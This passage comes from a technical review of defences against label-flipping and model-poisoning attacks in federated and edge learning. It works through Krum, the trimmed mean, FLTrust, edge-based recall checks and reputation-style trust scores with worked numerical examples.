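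Tavallaie and colleagues simulated 100 devices under ten edge servers, with 30 devices training in each round. The table gives the highest accuracy reached within 100 rounds when 40 devices labelled their data at random. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and the trimmed mean discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

| Data | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | SHFL |
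|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| MNIST, one digit per device | 88% | 75% | 47% | 75% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 52% | 48% | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, one class per device | 50% | 31% | 31% | 26% | 38% |

SHFL helped most where each device held a single class. On shuffled CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than plain averaging, probably because it removed useful clients along with the attackers. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the hierarchy, because the other methods had all 100 devices report directly to the cloud. The highest accuracies also don't show later collapses. In one run under a model-poisoning attack, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 14.1 per cent at round 26. The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to trust, because SHFL reached 97 per cent under attack while plain averaging reached 88 per cent without one.

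The logged cloud weights show a weakness in the scoring. Two model poisoners were training under edge servers 3 and 4, and the average weight was 1. In the first round, these two servers received weights of about 1.7, while the others received about 0.8. They still had higher weights than any honest server in the second round, and did not drop to the minimum of 0.1 until the third. The rule rewards closeness to the global model rather than honesty, so an edge server that returned the global model almost unchanged would score highest.

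### Ten clients drawn from fifty

Many defences assume that honest clients are in the majority. That may hold for the whole network but fail in a particular round, because a server usually trains with only some of its clients. Suppose that ten of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The number of malicious clients in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, apply to this problem:

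$$P(i \text{ malicious}) = \frac{\binom{10}{i}\binom{40}{10-i}}{\binom{50}{10}}.$$

On average two of the ten are malicious, but individual rounds vary considerably.

| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Chance of at least one such round in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 65.1% | almost 100% |
| 4 or more | 9.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 1.8% | 84% |
| 6 or more | 0.2% | 18% |

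A defence that looks for a single odd update will usually face at least two malicious ones, which may resemble each other. If five or more of the ten clients in a round are attackers, there is no honest majority, and this will probably happen at least once in 100 rounds. Some rules fail with fewer attackers. The usual guarantee for Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, requires at least $2f+3$ clients for $f$ attackers. With ten clients, it covers at most three attackers, and almost one round in ten has more.

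Maric and Abbas stress that breaking the assumption does not always ruin the model. How much one bad round matters depends on the attack. Models recover from flipped labels, so a bad round of label flipping does lasting harm mainly near the end of training. With model poisoning, a malicious majority can destroy the whole training run in one exchange, as Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*. A bad round can also corrupt trust scores. If the server scores clients by their agreement with the majority, it will lower the honest clients' scores in that round and carry the error into later rounds.

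Rounds without an honest majority are rare when clients are drawn at random each time, but fixed groups can make the problem permanent. If the 50 clients are instead assigned at random to five edge servers, ten to each, there is about a 9 per cent chance that some server lacks an honest majority, and it will lack one in every round until its clients change. An attacker who can choose where to put devices does not have to rely on chance. Five devices within range of one small edge server make up half its clients but only a tenth of the network.

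The simplest remedy is to draw more clients. With 20 of the 50 in each round, the share of rounds without an honest majority falls from 1.8 to about 0.002 per cent. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a general rule for the size of the draw. If a share $q$ of all clients is malicious and training lasts $T$ rounds, the server can keep an honest majority throughout, with probability at least $p$, by drawing

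$$\hat{n} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}.$$

For $q = 0.2$, 100 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, the rule gives 50 clients per round, which is every client in the example. The rule is cautious for small networks, and the exact calculation shows that 20 are enough here. In their experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 per round. An edge server with ten devices in range cannot draw 20, so it needs another remedy.

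Malinovsky and colleagues limit the damage malicious clients can do in a single round. In most rounds, clients send the change in their gradient since the previous step, and the method scales down any change that exceeds a limit based on how far the model has just moved. They proved that training still converges even if every client in some of these rounds is malicious. However, the method occasionally needs a larger group of clients to compute gradients over all their data, which is demanding for small devices.

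*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) restores the honest majority by including stored contributions from clients that are absent from a round. The server stores each client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients, and combines the stored values with the fresh ones in every round. In the example, it would always combine 50 contributions, ten of them malicious, whichever clients were drawn. With 20 per cent of clients malicious and 10 per cent taking part in each round, the method had the best accuracy of those compared, in a setting where existing methods failed. The server has to store a model-sized list of numbers for each client. Stored values also go out of date, so the method shrinks them in each round that a client misses.

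### Devices that move and drop out

The calculations so far assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to take part. At the edge of a mobile network that is doubtful, because honest devices lose their signal, run low on battery or drive away, while an attacker's plugged-in devices stay available. Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share of a round as

$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B + (N-f)\,p_H},$$

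where $f$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, and malicious and honest clients take part with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_H$. If the ten attackers are always available and the 40 honest clients are available a fifth of the time, then 10 of the 18 expected participants are malicious, or 56 per cent. Attackers can do better still by staying away from busy rounds and joining those with few participants.

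Maric and Abbas recommend that the server wait to average updates until enough clients have reported, and that it limit the weight of clients that take part unusually often. The limit would help against attackers whose devices are plugged in, but it would also penalise an honest roadside camera that has mains power and never moves.

Movement also shortens the record that a trust score depends on. In the simulations by Kianpisheh and colleagues, vehicles averaged 45 km/h. At that speed, a car crosses the 600-metre width of a base station's range in 48 seconds. If a round took ten seconds and the server drew a fifth of its clients each time, it would receive about one update from that car before losing contact. That is little evidence for distinguishing an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

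A server may have too little history of a client even when the client doesn't move. Allouah and colleagues note that when a server draws clients from a much larger population, each may take part in so few rounds that methods relying on its earlier gradients become impractical. When clients do move, an attacker can escape a bad score by going to the next base station unless the score follows it. Edge servers could pass scores on, but this only works if the client keeps the same identity and the next server trusts the previous one, since a compromised server could pass on good scores for malicious clients.

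### Checking each class at the edge

A defence that needs only one round works even when clients have short histories, and an edge server is well suited to running one because it receives individual updates. *Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024), from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, detects attackers by the drop in recall that label flipping causes. For each class, the edge server compares the recall of each client's model with that of its own combined model. A client that has relabelled cars as lorries returns a model that misses many cars, so the gap for that class is large. Unlike SHFL, the method needs no advance estimate of how many clients are malicious. The study reports better detection and lower delay than checks in the cloud.

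Once the server finds a suspicious client, it can exclude the whole update (Zero Tolerance in the study) or set only the last-layer changes for the flipped class to zero (Zero Masking). Masking keeps what the client has learned about other classes. A companion paper, *Decentralized Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), also tests subtracting, clipping and reweighting the suspicious part.

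In the example of the five roadside cameras, the benefit of masking depends heavily on which classes the server masks. One malicious camera cut the growth of the car's lead over the lorry from 0.5 to 0.1. If the server masks the malicious changes for "car" alone, the lead grows by 0.24, because the false push towards "lorry" remains. If it masks both classes, the lead grows by 0.40, and if it excludes the camera and averages the other four, the lead grows by the full 0.5. In a real network, false labels also alter the earlier layers, and masking the last layer doesn't undo those changes. Masking therefore makes most sense when the client's other data are valuable.

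Honest clients with skewed data are the main difficulty for this approach. A camera that never films lorries may return a model that has become worse at recognising them, and its low recall will look like the result of flipped labels. The edge server must also obtain labelled test examples to measure recall.

### Changing the model or the participants

Two defences designed for MEC are meant to make poisoning harder before any bad update arrives. The first, from *Multi-Model based Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Benzaïd and Taleb, 2024), varies the structure of the model that each device trains. In every round, a coordinator assigns each device one of two small neural networks, with 28 or 32 units in the hidden layer. An attacker who assumes that everyone trains the global model uploads an update of the wrong size, which the server rejects after counting its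 parameters. Because models of different sizes can't be averaged, each base station uses them to label a common set of 2,400 unlabelled examples and then trains the global model on those labels.

The test used ten vehicle-mounted detectors of denial-of-service attacks, of which three to five were compromised. At most 60 per cent of the devices could receive the global structure in any round. Without the defence, poisoning cut accuracy from 92 to 15 per cent by the sixth round. Assigning structures at random recovered only 9 percentage points, while assigning them by reinforcement learning, which improves its choices by trial and error, brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. The size of that difference is puzzling because the learning system's inputs were transmission rates and current assignments, neither of which identifies a compromised device.

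The second defence, which Kianpisheh and colleagues published in 2025, changes which devices take part in training. It monitors the traffic arriving at each device, because an attacker who takes over a device remotely has to send it commands. A small recurrent neural network reads ten successive traffic records and predicts the risk that the device is about to be compromised. A reinforcement learning algorithm then selects the next round's participants by weighing accuracy against delay, with a penalty for including any device whose predicted risk is 75 per cent or more.

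In each simulated run, the attacker targeted two to four of the ten devices. Without an attack, accuracy rose to 92 per cent over five rounds. Under a crude model-poisoning attack, it fell to 5 per cent. Blocking two devices at random raised accuracy to at most 57 per cent, while the traffic-based defence excluded 92 to 96 per cent of malicious models and raised accuracy to 88 per cent. Against a subtler attack that keeps malicious parameters within the normal range, the defence excluded 87 to 94 per cent of malicious models, and accuracy reached 86 per cent.

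The predictor was much weaker than these results suggest. It missed 27 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 24 per cent of harmless sequences, so it would wrongly flag one or two of seven honest devices in a typical round. The selection system must therefore have excluded many devices that the predictor had not flagged with high confidence. With only ten devices, each mistaken exclusion removes a noticeable part of the training data. Kianpisheh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in early rounds mainly to false alarms.

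Both defences target attackers who take control of a device and write its update, and neither experiment included data poisoning. An owner who mislabels their own data still runs the assigned model with the genuine software, so the upload has the right number of parameters, and the owner does not need to send the device any suspicious traffic.

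## What can a server learn about a client from a single round?

A server with no history of its clients can measure each update's size, direction, distance from the other updates and effect on accuracy. Clients may also send figures about themselves. Label flipping changes some of these signals much more than others, and each signal can make some honest clients look like attackers.

### Testing updates on the server's own data

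If the server holds a validation set (a small set of correctly labelled examples), it can check whether a client's update helps. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes the basic method. For each client, the server builds the next model with and without the client's update and compares the two error rates on the validation set. It then drops the $c$ clients whose updates raise the error most and averages the rest. A variant compares the loss instead, which also reflects changes in confidence too small to alter any prediction.

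Overall error barely changes when attackers flip the labels of a single class. The class-by-class check described earlier for edge servers avoids this problem, but it needs more images, because with only ten per class a single image changes recall by ten percentage points.

Either check can wrongly flag honest clients that hold data from few classes. For example, including the update from a camera at a lorry depot can raise the error on a balanced validation set, even if that camera is the network's only source of lorry images. A fixed $c$ makes this worse, because the server drops $c$ clients even when there are no attackers. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the 2019 paper itself found this use of validation data ineffective in many cases.

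*Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes another test, which drops updates whose predictions on public data have high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread across several classes. The test seems poorly suited to label flipping, because a model trained on consistently flipped labels can assign high probability to the wrong class.

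### Size and direction

The size of an update $u$, written $\lVert u\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To compare its direction with that of a reference update $v$, servers usually compute the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

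In the example of the five roadside cameras, an honest camera changes the constants for car, lorry and bus by (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), and the malicious one changes them by (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1). The updates' sizes are 0.37 and 1.07, and the cosine between them is −0.90, so both size and direction distinguish the attacker. But that model has only three parameters, all in the last layer, which makes up a tiny part of the update in a large network.

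In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) compared two updates from the same client. The client trained a network of 11 million parameters on its share of CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with its cat images relabelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Size, honest | Size, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
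| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Outputs for cat and dog | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Outputs for the other classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

An angle of 0.41 degrees has a cosine of 0.99997, so a server that compared whole updates could not detect this attack. Jebreel and colleagues explain that false labels barely affect the early layers, which extract features common to all classes. *FL-Defender* (2022) reports that honest and malicious updates have similar sizes and angles in large models.

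However, the figures for the whole update may exaggerate the similarity. The whole update is about 4,800 times the size of its output-layer part, but the ratio should be about 50 if all parameters changed by similar amounts. This may be because the update included the running statistics that such networks store to normalise their data, and these statistics would change almost identically in both runs.

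The output layer is the better place to look. The defence by Jebreel and colleagues finds the two classes whose outputs changed most, sorts the clients into two clusters by those outputs, and drops the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed. It needs no labelled data. But it always drops one cluster, so it removes honest clients when nobody is attacking.

Even in the output layer, a server can't use an update's direction to tell a false label from an unusual true one. The honest depot camera from earlier, whose lorries are small vans that look like cars, could send exactly the same update as the malicious client, with a cosine of −0.90. Jebreel and colleagues found a similar overlap on MNIST when each client held a single digit. Clients that relabelled 7s as 1s sent updates very close to those of honest clients that held only 1s. The server can't rely on an update's size either, since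 any honest client whose data the current model gets wrong will send a large update.

### Distance from the other updates

A server without reference data can compare clients' updates with one another. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum do this as they combine the updates, but they do not keep a score for any client between rounds.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean, which both treat each parameter separately. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may behave in any way. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest.

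Krum, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compares whole updates. With $N$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, each client's score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $C_i$ contains the $N-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score. It leaves distant updates out of the sum because they would otherwise give colluding attackers a way in. Some of them could send extreme values to shift the average of all the updates, and another could send that average and be closest to the group as a whole.

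In the first section's example, clients A to D sent +0.10, +0.12, +0.08 and +0.11, and the malicious client E sent −0.60. The median is +0.10. Removing the highest and lowest values leaves +0.08, +0.10 and +0.11, with a mean of +0.097. Krum with $f = 1$ scores each update by summing its squared distances to the two closest other updates. D is 0.01 from both A and B, so its score is 0.0002. A and B each score 0.0005, C scores 0.0013 and E scores 0.95. Krum adopts D's update because it has the lowest score.

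| Rule | Result | Attackers it assumes | Most attackers among ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | −0.038 | none | 0 |
| Median | +0.100 | fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.097 | no more than the number trimmed from each end, which must be under half | 4 |
| Krum | +0.110 | $2f + 2 < N$ | 3 |

Of the three robust rules, only the median does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. Suppose the assumptions fail because D is also malicious and sends −0.60. The median is still +0.08, but trimming one value from each end now leaves one malicious value, and the trimmed mean falls to −0.14. If the server sets $f = 2$ for Krum, each update's score depends only on its distance to the closest other update. D and E are identical, so they score zero and Krum selects −0.60.

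Yin and colleagues tested the median and trimmed mean against label flipping on MNIST, with shuffled data spread over 40 machines. Two of the machines reversed the order of their labels. A logistic regression model reached 76.8 per cent accuracy with the plain mean, 87.2 with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean, against 88.0 without an attack. They also proved that no rule can remove the harm entirely. If each of $N$ clients holds $m$ examples and a share $q$ of the clients is malicious, the error is at least of the order

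$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mN}}.$$

Adding more clients reduces only the second term. The first term comes from the attack and shrinks only if attackers make up a smaller share of clients or each client has more data.

These results assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. If E in the example is honest and holds the only examples of a rare case, the correct equal-weight average is −0.038, and all three rules move the parameter the wrong way. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed how much accuracy this can lose without any attacker, using a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others and clients' data differed. Plain averaging reached 98.75 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.90 and the median 80.36. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two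 or three most common digits.

A server can first average the updates in small random groups, then apply the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the individual updates do. However, one malicious client contaminates its whole group's average. With ten clients in pairs, two attackers can affect two of the five averages, which raises their share from 20 to 40 per cent. The median can in principle still tolerate two bad averages, but Krum allows for only one bad input out of five. A small edge server may have too few clients for grouping to help.

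### Figures that clients report about themselves

Some servers have each client report how well a model performs on the client's own data. This adds little overhead and needs no labelled data at the server, but the report depends on labels that the server can't check.

The least useful figure is the accuracy of the client's own model after local training. In the camera example, the malicious camera can train until its model classifies its image of a car as a lorry. The label is also "lorry", so the camera correctly reports 100 per cent accuracy, as an honest one would. False labels can be just as easy to learn in larger datasets. If an attacker swaps labels in pairs, a network that scores 90 per cent on the true labels would score the same on the swapped ones if its outputs were swapped in the same way. Relabelling every dog as a cat makes the task easier, because the model no longer has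 to tell the two apart. The attacker may then report higher accuracy than honest clients without tampering with the report.

The shared model's accuracy on the client's labels, measured before local training, is more informative. A model that recognises cars will appear to fail on cars labelled "lorry". In *FedAgain* (2026), a method for identifying kidney stones in endoscope images, each client reports the shared model's error on its own validation data and how far the parameters moved during training, and the server combines the two into a trust score. The server could recompute the movement from the parameters it receives, but it cannot verify the error.

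Honest clients with difficult classes also report low accuracy, which is why a check of this kind excluded most of them in the earlier experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Suppose the shared model recognises 95 per cent of cars and 60 per cent of buses. An honest camera with nine buses for every car will report about 63.5 per cent, while one with nine cars for every bus will report 91.5 per cent. Rahman and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that each client's mix of classes would predict:

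$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\hat{A}_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the accuracy that client $j$ reports, $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of its examples labelled $k$, and $\hat{A}_k$ is the model's estimated accuracy on class $k$. Both honest cameras then score about zero, and clients with flipped labels should score below it. In the experiment with strongly skewed data and no attackers, this adjustment reduced wrongful exclusions to almost none.

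The estimates $\hat{A}_k$ also come from the clients' reports, so attackers who hold most of a class can lower the accuracy expected for it and hide their own shortfall. Attackers can also fake their reports by training on flipped labels but measuring accuracy on the true ones. Rahman and colleagues proved that, in the first round, no detector that uses only the reports can distinguish such a client from an honest one with similar data. Later reports can expose the attacker, because the shared model has learned some of the false labels by then. On moderately skewed CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of clients malicious, the adjusted reports exposed 62 per cent of the fakers. Adding a check on the direction of the last-layer update exposed all of them. On strongly skewed data, the two checks together found only one of 24.

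An attacker must control the client's software to fake the accuracy it reports. One who can only feed the device false data can't make it measure accuracy on the true labels, so accuracy before training is stronger evidence against that attacker. Accuracy after training is weak evidence against both kinds of attacker.

### FLTrust, a score based on the server's own data

A low trust score doesn't by itself stop an attacker who can write the update directly. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a server combines updates using fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can force any result. A client with a tenth of the usual weight only has to send an update ten times as large to have the same effect. FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, therefore limits each update's size as well as scoring its direction.

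The server first collects a small, correctly labelled dataset, called the root dataset, which has 100 examples in most of the experiments. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google employees typing on Gboard to produce such data. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would on its own data, and obtains a reference update $u_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

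$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big).$$

The server then rescales every update to the size of the reference and takes the mean weighted by trust:

$$\bar{u}_i = \frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\bar{u}_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

Finally, it adds $g$, multiplied by a step size, to the current parameters. The amount of data a client declares does not affect the result, so an attacker gains nothing by overstating it. Each round's score does not depend on earlier rounds.

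Suppose three roadside cameras each have images of the car from the earlier example, and the server's root dataset contains the same car, correctly labelled. Camera A labels its images correctly, B labels a fifth of its images "lorry", and C labels all of them "lorry". The reference update is (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), with a size of 0.37.

| Camera | Update (car, lorry, bus) | Size | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
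|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.30, −0.20, −0.10) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | (+0.30, −0.20, −0.10) |
| B | (+0.10, 0.00, −0.10) | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 | (+0.26, 0.00, −0.26) |
| C | (−0.70, +0.80, −0.10) | 1.07 | −0.90 | 0 | no influence |

The weighted mean is (+0.28, −0.11, −0.17), which increases the car's lead over the lorry by 0.40. Three honest cameras would have increased it by 0.50, while plain averaging of these three updates would have reduced it by 0.30. FLTrust removes C, but B keeps 43 per cent of the total weight, and rescaling makes B's update 2.6 times as large. Cao and colleagues designed FLTrust to enlarge small updates because they expected most of them to come from honest clients, but partial flipping can also produce small updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust never gave a partly poisoned client a score of zero.

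Cao and colleagues tested each component on MNIST with unevenly distributed digits. Under label flipping, the full method had an error rate of 5 per cent. The error rose only to 6 per cent without rescaling, but to 90 per cent when negative scores were not set to zero. One reason may be that negative scores cancel positive ones in the denominator, which can make the weights very large or reverse their signs. When attackers planted a backdoor and enlarged their updates, leaving out rescaling raised the error to 94 per cent. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21 per cent, so using the clients' data still improved the model.

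The next table gives error rates when 20 per cent of clients reversed the order of their labels. The activity data come from the phones of 30 people, each treated as a client, and the other datasets have 100 simulated clients with uneven mixes of classes.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
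| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 14% | 15% | 26% | 21% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Phone activity | 3% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

FLTrust did best on all four. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the other three defences did worse than no defence. Most of Krum's error on CIFAR-10 came from the rule itself, because the error was already 54 per cent without an attack.

These experiments were favourable to a score based on direction, because every client took part in every round and took only one training step before reporting. Clients in FedAvg usually train for much longer, so honest updates can diverge more. Rahman and colleagues trained clients on moderately skewed CIFAR-10, with three passes over the data per round, and found that FLTrust gave zero weight to 44 per cent of honest clients in the final round.

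### When the server's data differ from the clients'

FLTrust treats the direction of the reference update as correct, so the root dataset has to resemble the clients' combined data. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the 100 root examples drawn from a single class. With ten classes, a balanced set has 10 per cent from each. The table gives FLTrust's error rates.

| Root examples from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, labels flipped | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, labels flipped |
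|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| 60% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 80% | 11% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate imbalance in the root dataset does little harm, but at 80 per cent the CIFAR-10 model is no better than guessing, even without an attack. When the reference is heavily biased, clients that share its bias get high scores and those that could correct it get low ones. An edge server could easily collect a biased root dataset by accident, for example by labelling a few hours of video from one camera outside a depot. It may also need new root data when the traffic changes. Because every score depends on the root dataset, an insider who poisons it can make the defence penalise honest clients.

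Cao and colleagues also proved that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The proof requires a loss function with a single minimum and a regular bowl-like shape, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it offers little assurance for an edge network whose cameras record different traffic.

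Scoring clients is also harder in small groups. *FoggyTrust* (2026) applies this kind of scoring within groups of ten clients, much as separate edge servers would. The grouping helped against model poisoning but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to two causes: flipped labels produce plausible updates that agree with one another, and a few wrong scores affect the average much more with ten clients than with 100. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* instead scores clients relative to their peers in the same round, so the result depends on who those peers are.

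## How does a trust score carry evidence from round to round?

A server that judges each round separately can miss an attacker whose updates are only slightly wrong. Suppose honest clients' updates average +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a malicious client's updates average +0.05 with the same spread. In any one round, the malicious update looks ordinary. Over 25 rounds, however, the standard deviation of an honest client's average is only about 0.01, so the attacker's average, which is 0.05 too low, stands out. The server can notice this only if it keeps some record of earlier rounds.

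Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a whole class of rules has this weakness. The class contains every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' identities in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. If a share $q$ of clients is malicious, there are training problems on which such a method is left with an error of at least the order of

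$$\frac{q\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds do not remove this error. The theorem assumes that honest clients share one data distribution, that attackers can send any update, and that the same clients are malicious throughout. If attackers could take over different clients in every round, methods with memory would face the same limit. The theorem also needs many attackers, at least 23 for 100 rounds, so it doesn't strictly apply to an edge server with ten clients.

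The remedy in the same paper is for each client to send its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient. Averaging partly cancels the noise in honest clients' gradients but not an attacker's steady push in one direction, so an ordinary robust aggregation rule can detect the push more easily. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested.

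A trust score stores far less than momentum, which preserves information about the updates themselves. The score is often a single number per client, and it can add up only the evidence that each round's check detects. If the check gives a pass or a fail and the attacker's +0.05 always passes, the attacker's trust stays perfect no matter how many rounds are recorded. A graded check that rates +0.05 slightly below +0.10 would give the server something to accumulate. The theorem is therefore a good argument for memory, but it doesn't show that any particular trust score is enough.

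### Exponential smoothing

The simplest trust score is a running average in which recent rounds count most:

$$T_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,T_{t-1}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the client's score for round $t$, computed from signals like those in the previous section, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing factor. Some papers instead use $\alpha$ for the weight on past trust, so a high value can mean that trust changes either quickly or slowly.

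*Trust Aware Federated Learning for Secure Bone Healing Stage Interpretation in e-Health* (Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues, 2026) starts every client at a trust of 1, uses a smoothing factor of 0.3 and excludes clients whose trust is below 0.75. Suppose a client's score drops to 0.2 and stays there. In the first bad round its trust is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76, so the server still uses its harmful update. In the second round its trust is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.592, so the server excludes the client.

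In general, a client that starts at trust $T_0$ and scores $s$ in every round has a trust of $s + (T_0 - s)(1-\alpha)^k$ after $k$ rounds. The table applies this formula to other smoothing factors, with the same starting trust and threshold.

| Smoothing factor | Trust after one round at 0.2 | Round of exclusion if the score stays at 0.2 | Round of exclusion if the score stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
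| 0.1 | 0.92 | 4th | 10th |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1st | 2nd |

A high smoothing factor catches attackers sooner, but it also excludes an honest client after one bad round. Even with a factor of 0.3, an honest client's trust will usually fall lower than the table shows, because few honest clients will have perfect trust beforehand. A client with a trust of 0.9 would drop to 0.69 after a single score of 0.2.

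Smoothing changes how long the server takes to react, but not which clients it eventually excludes. Trust always approaches the client's usual score, so an attacker who reliably scores 0.8 is never excluded. Only rounds in which the client takes part count towards the delay. If the server draws a fifth of its clients each round, a client's second bad score comes about five rounds after its first.

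### Counting good and bad rounds

The other main family of trust scores counts good and bad outcomes and estimates how likely the next one is to be good. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed such a score for online marketplaces. After $g$ good and $b$ bad outcomes, it is

$$T = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

A newcomer has a score of 0.5, and a client with seven good rounds and one bad has 8/10, or 0.8. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the counts. The counts also show how much evidence there is, which a smoothed average does not. A client with one good and one bad round scores 0.5, as does a client with 100 of each, but another bad round would lower the first client's score to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.498.

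*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) applies this to federated learning. In each round the server compares every update's direction with the average and counts the update as good or bad. It calculates each client's score with 3 and 6 in place of the formula's 1 and 2, so that early rounds move the score less, and multiplies the client's usual weight by the score. The server permanently blocks a client once the probability that at most half of its updates are good exceeds 95 per cent.

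They report that blocking takes at least five rounds. By the formula, five bad rounds in a row give a probability of 94.5 per cent, so a strict reading of the threshold would require six. In their tests, 30 per cent of clients gave all their examples the same label. On MNIST, the server took an average of 5 rounds to block these clients when there were 100 clients in total, but 13.7 rounds when there were ten. In the smaller group, which is closer in size to an edge server's, malicious updates must have passed the check in several rounds.

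A long good record can also protect a client that turns malicious. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the plain beta model assumes a fixed probability of success that never changes. After 70 good rounds, a client would need 70 bad ones to bring its score back to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor $\lambda$, which shrinks the old counts before the server adds the new outcome:

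$$g \leftarrow \lambda g + g_{\text{new}}, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b + b_{\text{new}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, another bad round takes a client from seven good rounds and one bad to 6.3 good and 1.9 bad, and its score falls from 0.80 to 0.72. More importantly, the total count cannot exceed 10, so the score of the client with 70 good rounds would drop below 0.5 after seven bad ones. Once the total is near its limit, the score behaves much like exponential smoothing with a factor of about 0.1, although it never reaches 0 or 1.

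Two counts can't distinguish a client that is always mediocre from one that alternates between excellent and terrible. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) extends the method to any number of rating levels, with one count for each. The Dirichlet distribution generalises the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning*, use three levels for clients: dissatisfied, neutral and satisfied. Trust is the average of the levels' weights, which are 0.01, 0.14 and 0.85, with each level weighted by its share of the total count. If a client starts with counts of (2, 2, 2), its trust is 0.33. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one satisfactory round changes the counts to (1.8, 1.8, 2.8), and

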